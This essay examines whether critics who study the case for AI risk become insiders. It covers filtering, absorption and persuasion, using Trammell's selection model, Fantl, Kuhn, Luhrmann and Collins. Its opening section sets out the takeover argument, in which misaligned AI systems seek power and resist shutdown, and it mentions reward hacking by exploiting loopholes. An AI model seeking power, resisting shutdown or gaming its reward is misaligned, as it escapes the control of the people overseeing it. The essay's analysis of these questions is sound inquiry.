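# Whether detailed engagement turns outside critics of AI risk into insiders

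## What it means to be an outside critic or an insider

AI risk is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Researchers, funders and forum writers have developed the case for it since the early 2000s, and the case now has its own vocabulary, publication venues, and standard replies to standard objections. Anyone who wants to criticise it in detail has to read this literature, and usually ends up arguing with the people who wrote it. Some critics who did so came to accept the claim, some took jobs in the field, and some remained critics. Supporters can point to the converts as a sign that the arguments stand up to scrutiny. Sceptics can answer that religions and political movements also have converts, and that the people who study a doctrine longest are mostly believers.

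### The argument and the community around it

The usual argument is that companies will become able to build AI systems that plan and act on their own with great skill, and will have strong incentives to do so. Aligned systems, whose goals fit what people want, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy. Some misaligned systems will then seek power, because resources and protection from shutdown help an agent reach almost any goal, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. If those systems succeed on a large enough scale, humanity permanently loses control of its future and may die out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out this argument in six premises about the period up to 2070, and *Why They Disagree* (2025) found much the same steps in the arguments of 12 speakers. Critics dispute several of these steps. In *Instrumental convergence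 and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to support the argument, since money would be useful to him too and he does not rob banks.

Writers and philosophers were the first to make this case. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many of today's researchers credit his essays and his long Harry Potter fan fiction with bringing them into the field. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom reached academic readers in 2003 with a thought experiment about a machine whose overriding goal is to make paperclips, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre on the subject at Berkeley. Most academics still kept their distance. Naomi Saphra, a researcher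 at Harvard, told Transformer that colleagues felt the kind of suspicion people feel toward someone recruiting for a religion.

A technical programme and new money turned the circle into a profession. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the programme to a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which recast the philosophers' worry as five research problems. They include reward hacking (a system scores well by exploiting a loophole) and safe exploration (a system learns by trial without doing damage). An engineer can work on either without holding any view about extinction. Much of the money came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Its early causes were malaria nets and deworming, and it now ranks AI among its top concerns. The movement's best-known funder, Coefficient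 Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication it also funds.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the AI safety field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain the community. The paper sketches a typical path through it. A computer science student joins a campus club, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading forum papers about how to make such models safer. In this sketch, the student makes the friends, does the reading, forms the belief and starts the career within a few years, so an observer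 would struggle to tell which of these led to the others.

The AI safety community here means the researchers, funders, organisations and forums that work on AI risk as a shared problem. Thorstad lists the kinds of organisation: non-profits, government institutes, grantmakers, university centres, dedicated research laboratories, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most advanced systems. Entry has become competitive. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer put its admission rate close to Harvard's.

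An insider is someone with a job, funding or a regular place in the AI risk community, whatever they believe about the risk. An outside critic disputes the case for AI risk and has none of those things. Detailed engagement means sustained reading, writing and argument about the case on its own terms. Signing an open letter or dismissing the idea in an interview is not enough. An informed outsider is an outside critic who knows the arguments well enough that insiders accept their summary of them.

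That last definition depends on the judgement of insiders, who may think that anyone who disagrees has failed to understand. Raemon, a regular writer on the rationalist forum LessWrong, commented there in 2025 that the replies of well-known critics had seemed to him to miss the main points. He added that he had since seen critics deal with most of the real points, though none had convinced him that the risk was small. As his second remark shows, the test should apply to the critic's summary, which an insider can accept while rejecting every conclusion the critic draws from it.

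### Belief, role and language

Becoming an insider can mean any of three changes, which need not happen together. A critic may come to think catastrophe is more likely, may take a job or make friends in the AI risk community, or may learn to speak and publish as its members do.

The usual measure of belief in AI risk is p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. Estimates vary partly because "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others.

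Not all insiders give high estimates of AI risk. *Big Picture AI Safety* is a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. One interviewee, Nora Belrose, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%. She worried more about wealth and power becoming permanently concentrated, which she put at around 5%, so her p(doom) is 1% or about 6% depending on what one counts. Another interviewee, Alex Turner, rejected the standard story of a misaligned system that seizes control, because language models usually grasp what a short request means. He did think a takeover was possible if a human ordered one. Seven of the 17 accepted the standard story to some degree and two explicitly opposed it; the others did not necessarily take a position. The interviewer acknowledges that everyone he approached was already at least somewhat convinced that AI posed an existential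 risk, so the sample cannot show how many insiders doubt it altogether.

People can change roles without changing their beliefs. Jacob Coxon was still alarmed about AI when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and he publicly warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The opposite case, in which a critic becomes an insider, is probably common. A critic who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 3% may decide that this is high enough to matter and accept a grant to study the problem, without changing the estimate. An acquaintance who sees only the new role will wrongly conclude that the critic has changed their mind.

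Language here covers both the terms people use and the venues where they discuss AI risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. In a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. Two of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* complained about the jargon and thought that words such as "x-risk" (existential risk) put newcomers off. Gillian Hadfield, another of the 17, had the standing of an expert but used different terms from most of the others. She feared AI systems that cannot follow social and legal rules, and a collapse of trust in the institutions that come to rely on them. Much of the discussion takes place on LessWrong and its more selective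 offshoot, the Alignment Forum. An author needs the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, so someone can work on alignment professionally and still not be admitted.

Insiders' vocabulary also makes beliefs harder to measure. Someone who has never estimated the probability of the end of the world may say "very unlikely" before joining a forum and "5%" a year later, without changing what he expects to happen. Studies that compare numerical estimates from before and after engagement have to allow for this.

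The familiar insider believes in the risk, works on it and is fluent in its terms, but some people have only one or two of these traits. Belrose and Turner worked on the risk and were fluent in the terms but did not hold the usual belief. An informed outsider has only the fluency. Most outside critics have none of the three traits. Since September 2026, many people may have come to believe in the risk from the news without working on it or learning the terms. A critic who "became an insider" could have gained any of these traits, but only a change of belief bears directly on whether the arguments are good.

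### Four explanations and what each would lead one to observe

Suppose most people who have studied the case for AI risk at length accept it. Four explanations could account for this, and more than one could apply.

The persuasion explanation is that people change their minds because the arguments are good. Raemon describes his own change this way. He held back at first because he could imagine a clever arguer convincing him of something false, then gradually changed his mind over four years, partly because the critics' replies were weak. But his evidence depended on which critics had replied.

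If filtering is the right explanation, nobody has to change their mind. People who find the case unconvincing stop early, and those who remain mostly believe it. The economist Philip Trammell described how this could happen in a passage reproduced in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025). He drew the testable prediction that most people would remain unpersuaded if they were picked at random and made to hear every argument.

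Absorption is the explanation that language, friends, status and pay draw people in, independently of the arguments. The conditions for it exist. Transformer reported that AI safety researchers around San Francisco typically have close friends, colleagues and partners in the same field, and that funders and researchers often live and work in the same few buildings. Four of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that many members of the AI safety community defer to a few leaders, and one of them suspected that people often do so without noticing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) links such close networks to a risk of intellectual monoculture. None of this shows that friends or salaries changed anyone's mind, because people who already agree also tend to befriend and hire one another.

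The remaining possibility is that outside events changed the person's mind. AI systems have improved very quickly, and someone who watched them improve might have become worried without reading any forum posts. News can have the same effect. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, Axios reported, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

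The explanations differ in what they lead one to expect:

| Explanation | When a person's belief changes | People paid to hear the arguments | People who never engage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | After meeting particular arguments, and before any job or grant | Change about as much as volunteers who started from the same view | Stay as they were |
| Filtering | Hardly at all; those who continue believed more from the start | Mostly remain unconvinced | Stay as they were |
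| Absorption | After a new job, grant, city or set of friends | Change little if they listen among strangers and then go home | Stay as they were |
| Outside events | Around new AI systems and public warnings | Change no more than a comparison group that heard nothing | Change at about the same time as everyone else |

Timing is the most useful of these observations and the easiest to misread. A first job is a late sign that someone has become an insider, because they may have spent two years on the forums and made friends there before applying for anything. Even if their belief in AI risk rose before they took the job, those friends could have been the cause. The effects of reading and news are also hard to separate, because a striking new AI system alarms people and sends them to the forums in the same month. A researcher would need to compare readers with people who saw the same news but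 did not read the arguments.

Paying people to listen keeps the unconvinced from dropping out, so a large change of mind among paid listeners would be strong evidence that filtering is not the whole explanation. A small change would be harder to interpret. It would be consistent with filtering but also with absorption, because a few weeks of paid reading give people no salary to protect and few friends to disappoint. Any change would also show only that the arguments are persuasive. A skilled advocate might do as well with a false conclusion, so a good experiment would also present the opposing case and measure how far it moves listeners.

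Departures can also help distinguish absorption from persuasion. A belief that came from absorption should weaken when the person leaves the job and the social circle, while one that came from persuasion should last until a better counterargument comes along. A resignation such as Coxon's is weak evidence on this point, because a researcher can leave a company and keep the friends he made there.

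### What case histories leave out

Most public discussion of the question relies on stories about named critics who read the arguments and either changed sides or did not. These stories can show the order of events in one person's life, particularly if the person wrote things down at the time, but they can't show how often engagement changes minds, because nobody counts the critics who read the arguments and left unconvinced. Converts have a reason to publish essays about the change, and the community has a reason to share them. A physicist who spends three weekends on the forums, finds the case weak and goes back to physics usually publishes nothing. Ten published conversions could mean a rate of one in two if twenty critics read seriously, or one in two hundred if two thousand did.

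Stories of people who stayed outside have a similar gap. The well-known critics are those who thought the subject worth years of writing, and they may differ from the silent majority of doubters in temperament, profession or funding. One informed outsider is enough to refute the claim that everybody who understands the arguments accepts them. To estimate how often critics who engage with the arguments come to accept them, someone would have to enrol critics before they began to read, record what they believed, and then track down those who stopped reading.

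## Why most people who hear every argument may already believe

Filtering can happen without bias, bad faith or social pressure. In the post that Noosphere89 reproduced, Trammell describes how, when people make sensible decisions about their own time, those who end up well read on a claim can be the ones who believe it, whether or not it is true. His examples are the claims that donors and talented people can do more good through AI safety research than through anything else, and that Sikhism is true.

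### Trammell's model and a worked example

A person hears a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. She judges the round's strength with some random error. These errors average zero, so a large audience judges the round correctly on average, even though its members disagree. If she finds the round too weak, she leaves. Otherwise she explains why she still objects, and the "evangelist" (possibly a search engine) answers with another round of arguments. The process then repeats.

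The errors average zero among everyone who hears a round, but people who overrate the round are more likely to stay for the next one, so those who stay have overrated it on average. A weaker round keeps fewer people, and they have overrated it by more. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average overrating is 1.4 standard deviations when 20% of the audience find the round good enough to stay, and 0.35 when 80% do.

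Now suppose there are 1,000 people and five rounds, and only those who accept every round end up believing the claim. In one version, 20% accept round one, and 80% of the people who hear each later round accept it. In the other, the opening is much better, and 80% accept round one too.

| Round | Weak opening: hear it | Weak opening: accept it | Strong opening: hear it | Strong opening: accept it |
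|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 2 | 200 | 160 | 800 | 640 |
| 3 | 160 | 128 | 640 | 512 |
| 4 | 128 | 102 | 512 | 410 |
| 5 | 102 | 82 | 410 | 328 |

With the weak opening, 102 of the original 1,000 people hear round five and 82 of them believe, which is 80% of those who heard everything but only 8% of the original group. With the strong opening, 410 people hear round five and 328 believe, which is again 80% of those who heard everything but about a third of the original group. Someone who met only the people who had heard everything would find the same share of believers in both cases, and could not tell which one had the weak opening.

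Let *p*₁ be the share of people who accept round one, *p*₂ the share of those who hear round two who accept it, and so on. Out of *N* people, *N* × *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄ hear round five and *N* × *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄*p*₅ believe. Dividing the second number by the first gives *p*₅. The share of believers among people who hear every round therefore depends only on how many of them accept the last one, and doesn't measure the strength of the case up to that point.

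In this example, people who read further are also more likely to believe. With the weak opening, 8% of all 1,000 people believe, compared with 41% of those who reached round two, 51% of those who reached round three and 64% of those who reached round four. Yet making everyone read to the end would not be expected to add any believers, because the other 918 people each reject at least one round that belief requires. *Conspiracy Theorists Aren't Ignorant* describes the same pattern, in which people who believe a conspiracy theory probably know more about its subject than people who dismiss it.

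None of this counts against the claim itself, since a true but strange theory would also lose most of its audience early. Noosphere89 adds that in some fields a few exceptional people do much of the important work, and they may recognise a truth well before their colleagues can. A small group with an extreme belief could be ahead of everyone else, or it could be the people who remained after the doubters left, and outsiders have trouble telling which. The post quotes a speaker who thinks cognitive ability matters less in machine learning than in theoretical physics or pure mathematics, because experiments and engineering have mattered so much there. If he is right, insiders have less reason to assume that outsiders cannot follow the case for AI risk.

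### What happens when the assumptions fail

The example assumes that the rounds are independent, so accepting one doesn't predict whether a person will accept the next. Real audiences are more mixed. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people are receptive and accept any round 90% of the time, while the other 800 are doubtful and accept any round 30% of the time. Although all five rounds are equally good, 42% of hearers accept round one and 87% accept round five, because 131 of the 138 people still listening by then are receptive. To an insider who has watched many newcomers, the fifth argument would seem about twice as convincing as the first. When independence fails in this way, even *p*₅ mostly reflects how receptive the remaining listeners are.

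The requirement that a believer accept every round matters in the opposite direction. Good later arguments may make up for a bad first one, so that anyone who accepts at least four of the five rounds believes. Suppose again that the opening is weak, with 20% accepting the first round and 80% accepting each later one. If people still leave at the first round they reject, about 102 of the 1,000 become believers. If all 1,000 hear everything, about 492 do. Most of the additional believers are people who disliked the opening but would have accepted the rest. Trammell's prediction that most people picked at random would remain unpersuaded barely holds in this case. Only an experiment that kept sceptics listening could show whether believers need to accept every round or just most of them.

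A case may also consist of several arguments, each enough on its own to support the conclusion. If five independent arguments each convince 20% of people, 67% will be convinced by at least one. Some defenders of the case for AI risk think it works this way, because things could go wrong in many different ways. Critics tend to see it as a chain of claims that must all be true. The more the case resembles a chain, the more people it loses along the way, so this disagreement affects how much filtering to expect as well as how large the risk is.

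Trammell's orderly sequence of rounds matters less. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the Noosphere89 post, pointed out that people might instead sample all the arguments at different rates and get fed up with the whole subject. He seems right that this would make little difference, since those who got fed up would still be missing from the group that had read everything.

People who stay in the field for reasons other than belief in the risk do more to weaken the filter. An engineer paid to work on reward hacking will hear the later arguments over lunch whether or not the first ones impressed her. Nora Belrose, who put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%, worked in the field and knew its arguments. The filter should have weakened as AI safety became a profession with jobs that don't require the belief. The share of believers among people who know the arguments could then fall even if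 the arguments stayed just as good.

### Why each sceptic's objection looks wrong

When a long and somewhat vague chain of reasoning seems plausible at each step, people drop out at different steps, and most listeners would accept the step that any given sceptic rejects. Trammell thought this was the most disturbing consequence of his model. In the version with the strong opening, 672 of the 1,000 people end up as sceptics: 200 reject round one, 160 round two, 128 round three, 102 round four and 82 round five. Each of them rejected a step that 80% of the people who heard it accepted.

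A believer can therefore truthfully tell each of the 672 sceptics that most people who have considered that sceptic's objection find it unconvincing, even though two-thirds of the audience reject the conclusion. Believers who handle objections one at a time never notice this majority, because only one in five people share the objection under discussion.

The arithmetic applies to a single reader as well as to a crowd. Carlsmith's version of the case for AI risk has six premises. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together a chance of about 26%. She ought to doubt the conclusion even though each step seems likely to her. To measure how persuasive such a case is, a researcher would have to ask the same people about all six premises and count how many accept all of them. Polling each premise separately would make the case look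 much more persuasive than it is.

The sceptics' numbers do not make them right, however. All 672 objections might be mistakes, and the replies to them might be excellent. But the believer can no longer conclude that the case has survived its critics just because most people reject a given objection.

### Missing critics and bad answers

A pseudonymous writer called 1a3orn noted a further consequence in a Twitter exchange that Noosphere89 copied below the post. If one stage of a movement's case is especially bad, fewer critics will reach the later stages, so fewer people will write objections to them. In the worked example, 472 people accept round one and then reject something later when the opening is strong, but only 118 do when it is weak. The later arguments are identical in both versions, but with the weak opening a quarter as many people can criticise them after hearing them.

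1a3orn compared this to the e-mail fraud in which a stranger promises a fortune in return for an advance fee. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Cormac Herley explains that the scammer wastes effort on each person who replies but does not pay. When good victims are rare, the scammer cannot make money without picking them out very accurately. In Herley's model, a tenfold fall in their density can cut the number the scammer finds a thousandfold. An absurd story about West African riches solves this problem because only the most gullible people answer it.

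In 1a3orn's view, an implausible belief or a rude leader can protect the rest of a doctrine in the same way. People who dislike the leader stop reading, and he can then boast that nobody has refuted him. Belief systems that repel critics early would tend to survive better whatever their members intended, and 1a3orn did not accuse anyone of planning this. Noosphere89 replied that his own account had assumed sincere truth-seekers, and that the filter causes problems even among them.

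The comparison fits AI risk only in part. A scammer needs a handful of victims and gains nothing from anyone else's good opinion. The AI safety community wants researchers to join it and governments to listen, so an opening that puts off most academics hurts its cause. The opening did put off some, such as Naomi Saphra's colleagues, who felt as though someone was recruiting them for a religion and probably left at about the first round. But the community later recast its concerns as engineering problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its doctrine benefits from keeping critics out. 1a3orn's mechanism may explain why there were few expert critics in the early years, but it is less useful for explaining the period since newspapers began covering the subject.

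In a reply to the post, Raemon argued that critics had engaged with the arguments, but badly. He had changed his mind over four years, partly because of the weakness of their replies. He gave the economist Robin Hanson as an example of someone whose replies had seemed to miss the main points. If intelligent people try to refute a case and produce only poor objections, that is some evidence that good objections are hard to find.

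Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are evidence, but thought they were only weak evidence, because the selection effect is strong and very difficult to remove. The worked example supports this view. With the weak opening, 800 of the 918 sceptics, or about seven in eight, left at round one and never heard round two. With the strong opening, 200 of 672 did, or about three in ten. A reader who collected replies at random would therefore find far more critics who seem not to understand the argument when its opening is weak. So we should expect uninformed criticism of a poor case as well as of a good one that sounds odd.

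Bad answers from critics would be much better evidence if the critics had heard everything and then had as long to prepare as the insiders. Few people are in that position, partly because there is little funding for counter-arguments. A sceptic who could have written a strong reply after two years of work may have only a first impression after a weekend. Raemon's later experience also limits his argument, because some of the better critics he read gave him other ways of looking at the problem that might change what people should do about it.

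### The case for declining to engage

Leaving early can be a considered choice as well as a loss of interest. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), argues that people should often refuse to engage open-mindedly with arguments against what they know. By his definition, an open-minded person must be willing to become less confident if she spends significant time on an argument, finds each step compelling and cannot expose a flaw, so merely hearing someone out is not enough. Fantl calls an argument that meets these conditions "apparently flawless".

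Apparently flawless arguments for false conclusions are common. Zeno's paradoxes seem to prove that nothing moves, and trick proofs seem to show that 1 equals 0. Most people cannot say exactly what is wrong with Zeno's reasoning, but they still know that things move. Fantl extends the point to controversial questions. When clever people have a motive to defend a false claim, a non-specialist should expect that some of them could produce an argument she cannot fault, so she learns little from meeting one. She may be unable to find the flaw only because her training is limited.

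Suppose a novice gives a claim a 5% chance of being true. She would find no flaw in the argument for it 90% of the time if the claim were true, and 60% of the time if it were false. Finding no flaw should then raise her estimate from 5% to about 7%. A specialist who would find no flaw only 10% of the time if the claim were false should move from 5% to about 32%. Fantl concludes that lack of expertise can make it easier to hold on to knowledge.

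Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that knowing an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it change one's confidence, just as knowing that a glass contains petrol is normally a decisive reason not to drink from it. He does not think people should always debate with their minds made up, because those who admit that nothing will move them are usually ineffective, and those who hide it are deceiving the other side. Miriam Schleifer McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, replies that closed-minded engagement can be worthwhile without deceit. Fantl accepts that this is probably possible, but thinks it takes unusual charm, particularly with strangers and online.

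The reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* thinks Fantl gives the wrong reason why novices can ignore clever arguments. The reviewer can't fault one logician's arguments that a statement and its negation can both be true, but can still reject that conclusion because most expert logicians are unconvinced. Being a novice would not be reason enough without knowing what the experts think. In one example, a novice and an expert agree, then meet an argument that neither can fault. The expert changes her mind because she is surprised to find no flaw. Fantl's view seems to allow the novice to see this and keep the same belief, which the reviewer finds absurd.

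This objection is especially damaging for anyone who wants to use Fantl's argument against AI risk. Someone who ignores a Holocaust denier can rely on historians' agreement, but AI experts' estimates of the risk run from effectively zero to 99%. An outsider can find experts who share her view, but she can't appeal to expert consensus to treat the question as closed.

A person may also know of arguments that she has never read. Fantl discusses a case from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in which someone studied an economic question carefully 15 years ago and now finds hundreds of newer articles on it. Ballantyne thinks her old belief is often no longer rational, even if her old reasons still seem good to her. Fantl is more optimistic, provided her original support was very strong. A critic who read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out, found it weak and moved on is in much the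 same situation, because he knows there have been replies to his objections but not what they are.

Fantl's permission applies only to people who know that the other side is wrong, and he admits that his book does little to help identify them. Gregory Stoutenburg, who reviewed it for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, thought the reasoning so tight that readers must either accept the dogmatism or doubt that anyone knows the answers to ordinary controversial questions. For a forecast about technology that does not yet exist, doubt is more natural. Few critics could claim to know that AI will never cause a catastrophe. The same goes for insiders, who could otherwise use Fantl's argument to stop reading their critics.

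Scott Alexander (2013), a psychiatrist and blogger popular with rationalists, defended refusal by citing his own gullibility. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander went on to read other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but whose theories contradicted one another. He concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless in that field, and went back to believing the professors.

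Alexander's rule is the limiting case of the calculation above. If a false argument would convince him as often as a true one, being convinced is no evidence, and he should keep the opinion he started with. He applies the rule to himself only in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks most people should apply it far more widely, because almost any skilled talker could otherwise mislead them. He suspects very intelligent people are especially at risk because they have seldom lost an argument badly enough to learn caution.

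Alexander raises the best objection to his own advice. People who cannot help taking arguments seriously are more likely to become followers of Velikovsky, but only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. If everyone refused to listen, a shared error would last forever. A rule of distrusting strange conclusions also protects whatever a person happened to believe first. Alexander notes that in some circles, denying astrology sounds weird. Among friends who all expect AI to be catastrophic, a newcomer who followed that rule would dismiss the sceptics.

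He had to read more to get out of the Velikovsky problem, because he could not have known that false theories convinced him as easily as true ones until he had tried several incompatible ones. An outsider could test herself on AI risk in the same way, by reading the best case for catastrophe and then the best case against it, though she would have to read well past the first round of arguments. If each case convinces her until she reads the other, she has reason to distrust her own judgement and keep her original estimate.

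## What studies of other communities show about learning a language without joining

An outsider who reads far into the debate has to learn the community's terms, and learning them may change her in ways that have little to do with the arguments. The absorption explanation depends on such changes. Scholars have looked for them among scientists, London witches, recruits to a new religion and philosophers, and several of these scholars learned the language of the group they were studying.

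### Translating a theory and going native in it

In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn asked how scientists with rival theories manage to talk to each other. He thought that a new theory changes which things scientists count as alike. Astronomers before Copernicus classed the sun and moon with Mars as planets, and astronomers after him classed the earth with Mars. Chemists similarly reclassified metals from compounds to elements. The old names mostly survive such a change, so two people can use the word "element" without trouble until they discover that they mean different things by it. Agreeing on definitions doesn't help, because each learned the word partly from examples and can't state the rule they follow.

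Kuhn suggests that the two sides treat each other as speakers of different languages and become translators. They first look for terms that cause trouble between the groups but not within either one. Then they use everyday words to work out how the other side would describe a case that they would describe differently. If they can stop attributing the differences to error or madness, they may become very good at predicting each other, and each side can state the other's theory in its own terms. An informed outsider has translated the case for AI risk in much the same way.

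Translation helps persuasion because it gives people a second-hand sense of the rival view's merits and defects, but Kuhn separates persuasion from conversion. Argument can persuade a person that the other view is superior. To convert, he must "go native", which means thinking and working in the new language instead of translating out of it. He can't choose to do this, however good his reasons. At some point he finds that he has slipped into the new language "without a decision having been made". Other people accept the new view but never convert. Kuhn's example is physicists who first met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age. Some found the theory entirely convincing but still used it as foreigners, relying on colleagues who were fluent in it.

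Detailed engagement with AI risk could therefore end in several ways. A critic might learn to translate the community's language and remain unconvinced, or accept that the risk is serious and still find the forums alien. More worryingly, she might start to think in the community's terms before she has judged its arguments. Kuhn does not say how often that happens. He says that good reasons give people a motive to convert and make conversion more likely, but his evidence comes from episodes in the history of science, and he does not count how they ended.

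Kuhn also gives ordinary evidence a larger role than his talk of conversion might suggest. A group with a new theory can usually point to a few concrete results that both sides describe in the same words but only one side can explain. These results are enough to persuade some people, especially newcomers who haven't yet learned either vocabulary. In AI safety, for example, a sceptic can see that a trained system scored well by exploiting a loophole without accepting the word "misaligned". Established scientists usually need the longer work of translation, which Kuhn thought most people find threatening. He believed that once a theory had overcome challenge after challenge, only blind stubbornness could explain continued resistance. But as Patton points out in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, he openly accepted that the sceptics might never change their minds.

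### What learning magic did to an anthropologist

Kuhn inferred from history that people slip into a new language. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann studied something close to this from the inside in *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (1989). She joined London groups that practised ritual magic to learn how educated people who had once been sceptical became committed to it. According to The New York Review of Books, one group included teachers, secretaries, actors, librarians, a nurse, an electrician and a lawyer, and a rather high proportion of the people she met worked with computers. She told the members about her research, though they tended to forget it, and she was initiated as a witch.

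Luhrmann called what happened to the members "interpretive drift". In a New York Times review, partly reprinted in The American Conservative's *Do Ideas Create Realities?*, Philip Zaleski describes this as people stumbling into a new way of living and afterwards putting together an ideology that justifies it. The change is often accidental, and they may never acknowledge it. On this account, a businessman takes up the rituals without first weighing the case for magic, learns what magicians look for, and later finds that magic seems reasonable to him.

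Much of the drift is in what the beginner learns to count as evidence. After a ritual to do with water, a magician might take a friend's tears or a burst pipe as a sign that it had worked. She might decide that a fertility spell cast for Mary had worked on Joan, who was standing next to her. Members remember the successes and forget the failures. If a ritual fails, they blame that ritual or the person who performed it and go on trusting the system. Suppose a magician would accept any of ten ordinary events as a result of her spell, and each has an independent 10% chance of happening the next day. She will see at least one "result" about 65% of the time even if magic does nothing.

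Magicians learn to notice what fits their assumptions, and so do people in other fields. Kirkus Reviews (2010) compares Luhrmann's magicians to lawyers or doctors, who inherit shared knowledge and, with it, self-sustaining assumptions. A medical student learns to see real fractures in X-rays that looked like grey smudges a year earlier, so a change in what someone notices after training isn't evidence that she is mistaken. But unlike the magician, the student can check her reading against what the surgeon finds.

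Practice changed what Luhrmann perceived as well as how she interpreted it. In *magic* (2011), she recalls doing visualisation exercises for thirty minutes a day over nine months. She would look round a room, close her eyes and rebuild it in her imagination, or take an imaginary walk and note where the picture failed. Her mental images grew sharper and lasted longer. One morning, after reading late into the night about Arthurian Britain, she woke and saw six druids by the window, beckoning to her. When she jumped out of bed, they were gone. She did not think they had been there in the flesh, but she remembered seeing them as distinctly as the notebook in which she wrote it down.

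In the interview *Tanya Luhrmann* (Macfarlane, 2022), Luhrmann described an earlier experience on a train. She was trying hard to understand a magician's book from the inside when she began to feel an electric current running through her. Before her fieldwork, she had expected to explain belief in magic through stories and shared interpretations. She changed her mind, according to *The anthropology of mind* (Luhrmann and Fortier, 2017), because she had had such an experience herself and found that others had too. She thinks a scholar can understand a group without first-hand experience, but that such experience adds something the scholar could not get otherwise.

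In the book she wrote, "I never have and do not now 'believe' in magic." Yet Zaleski reports that she described herself as "hooked", felt vital and electric after rituals, and was astonished by how pertinent the tarot cards seemed. He adds that she rejected the magical view largely because she stood to lose her credibility and career by accepting it. A practitioner writing in Witches & Pagans' *Experimental Magic* complained that she had taken part without ever really engaging.

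Career pressure of this kind has no bearing on whether magic is real, and neither do the pleasures of belonging to a coven. The American Conservative made the same point, that the harm to Luhrmann's career if she had believed is hardly an argument against the witches. The absorption explanation of AI risk usually includes only pressure towards the community, which offers friends and grants. A computer scientist whose department laughs at the subject faces the opposite pressure. If she studies AI risk for years and remains a critic, her colleagues may be part of the reason.

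Luhrmann's study is weaker evidence about how often practice changes people, because she studied those who stayed. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that she mentioned nobody whom magic had harmed or even disappointed. Some people may also have arrived with a suitable temperament. Luhrmann saw the typical magician as imaginative, self-absorbed and emotionally intense. Much later, she told Fortier that she had come to think disposition plays some role in people's choice of religion, and that she expected it to matter more in small religions that take effort to join. In a group like a coven, such filtering would be hard to distinguish from drift without testing people before they joined.

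### Passing for a physicist

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied his community for much longer than Luhrmann studied hers, and learned a language that is harder to fake. In 1972 he began studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), he and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the field's language without the ability to do its work. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners over a long period.

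Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with Interactional Expertise*, tested the idea with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions two hidden people and tries to tell which is pretending. Judges had trouble catching colour-blind people who pretended to have normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch who pretended to have it were much easier to catch. Collins and Evans think this is because colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, while most people without perfect pitch have hardly ever heard those who have it discuss what it is like.

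In the physics version, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions about the field. One asked whether a laser detector could measure a wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink without changing shape. A second gravitational-wave physicist and Collins each wrote answers, and nine researchers in the field compared the two sets and tried to pick the real physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins.

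Two wrong guesses prove little, since two people tossing coins would both be wrong one time in four. It matters more that the seven could not decide, because they were specialists reading about their own subject. Still, the test covered only one man and seven questions, and he answered in writing, without having to calculate anything or repair an instrument. The result supports the claim that someone can learn to talk like an expert without being able to do the expert's job, but it doesn't show how many people could do this or how long they would need.

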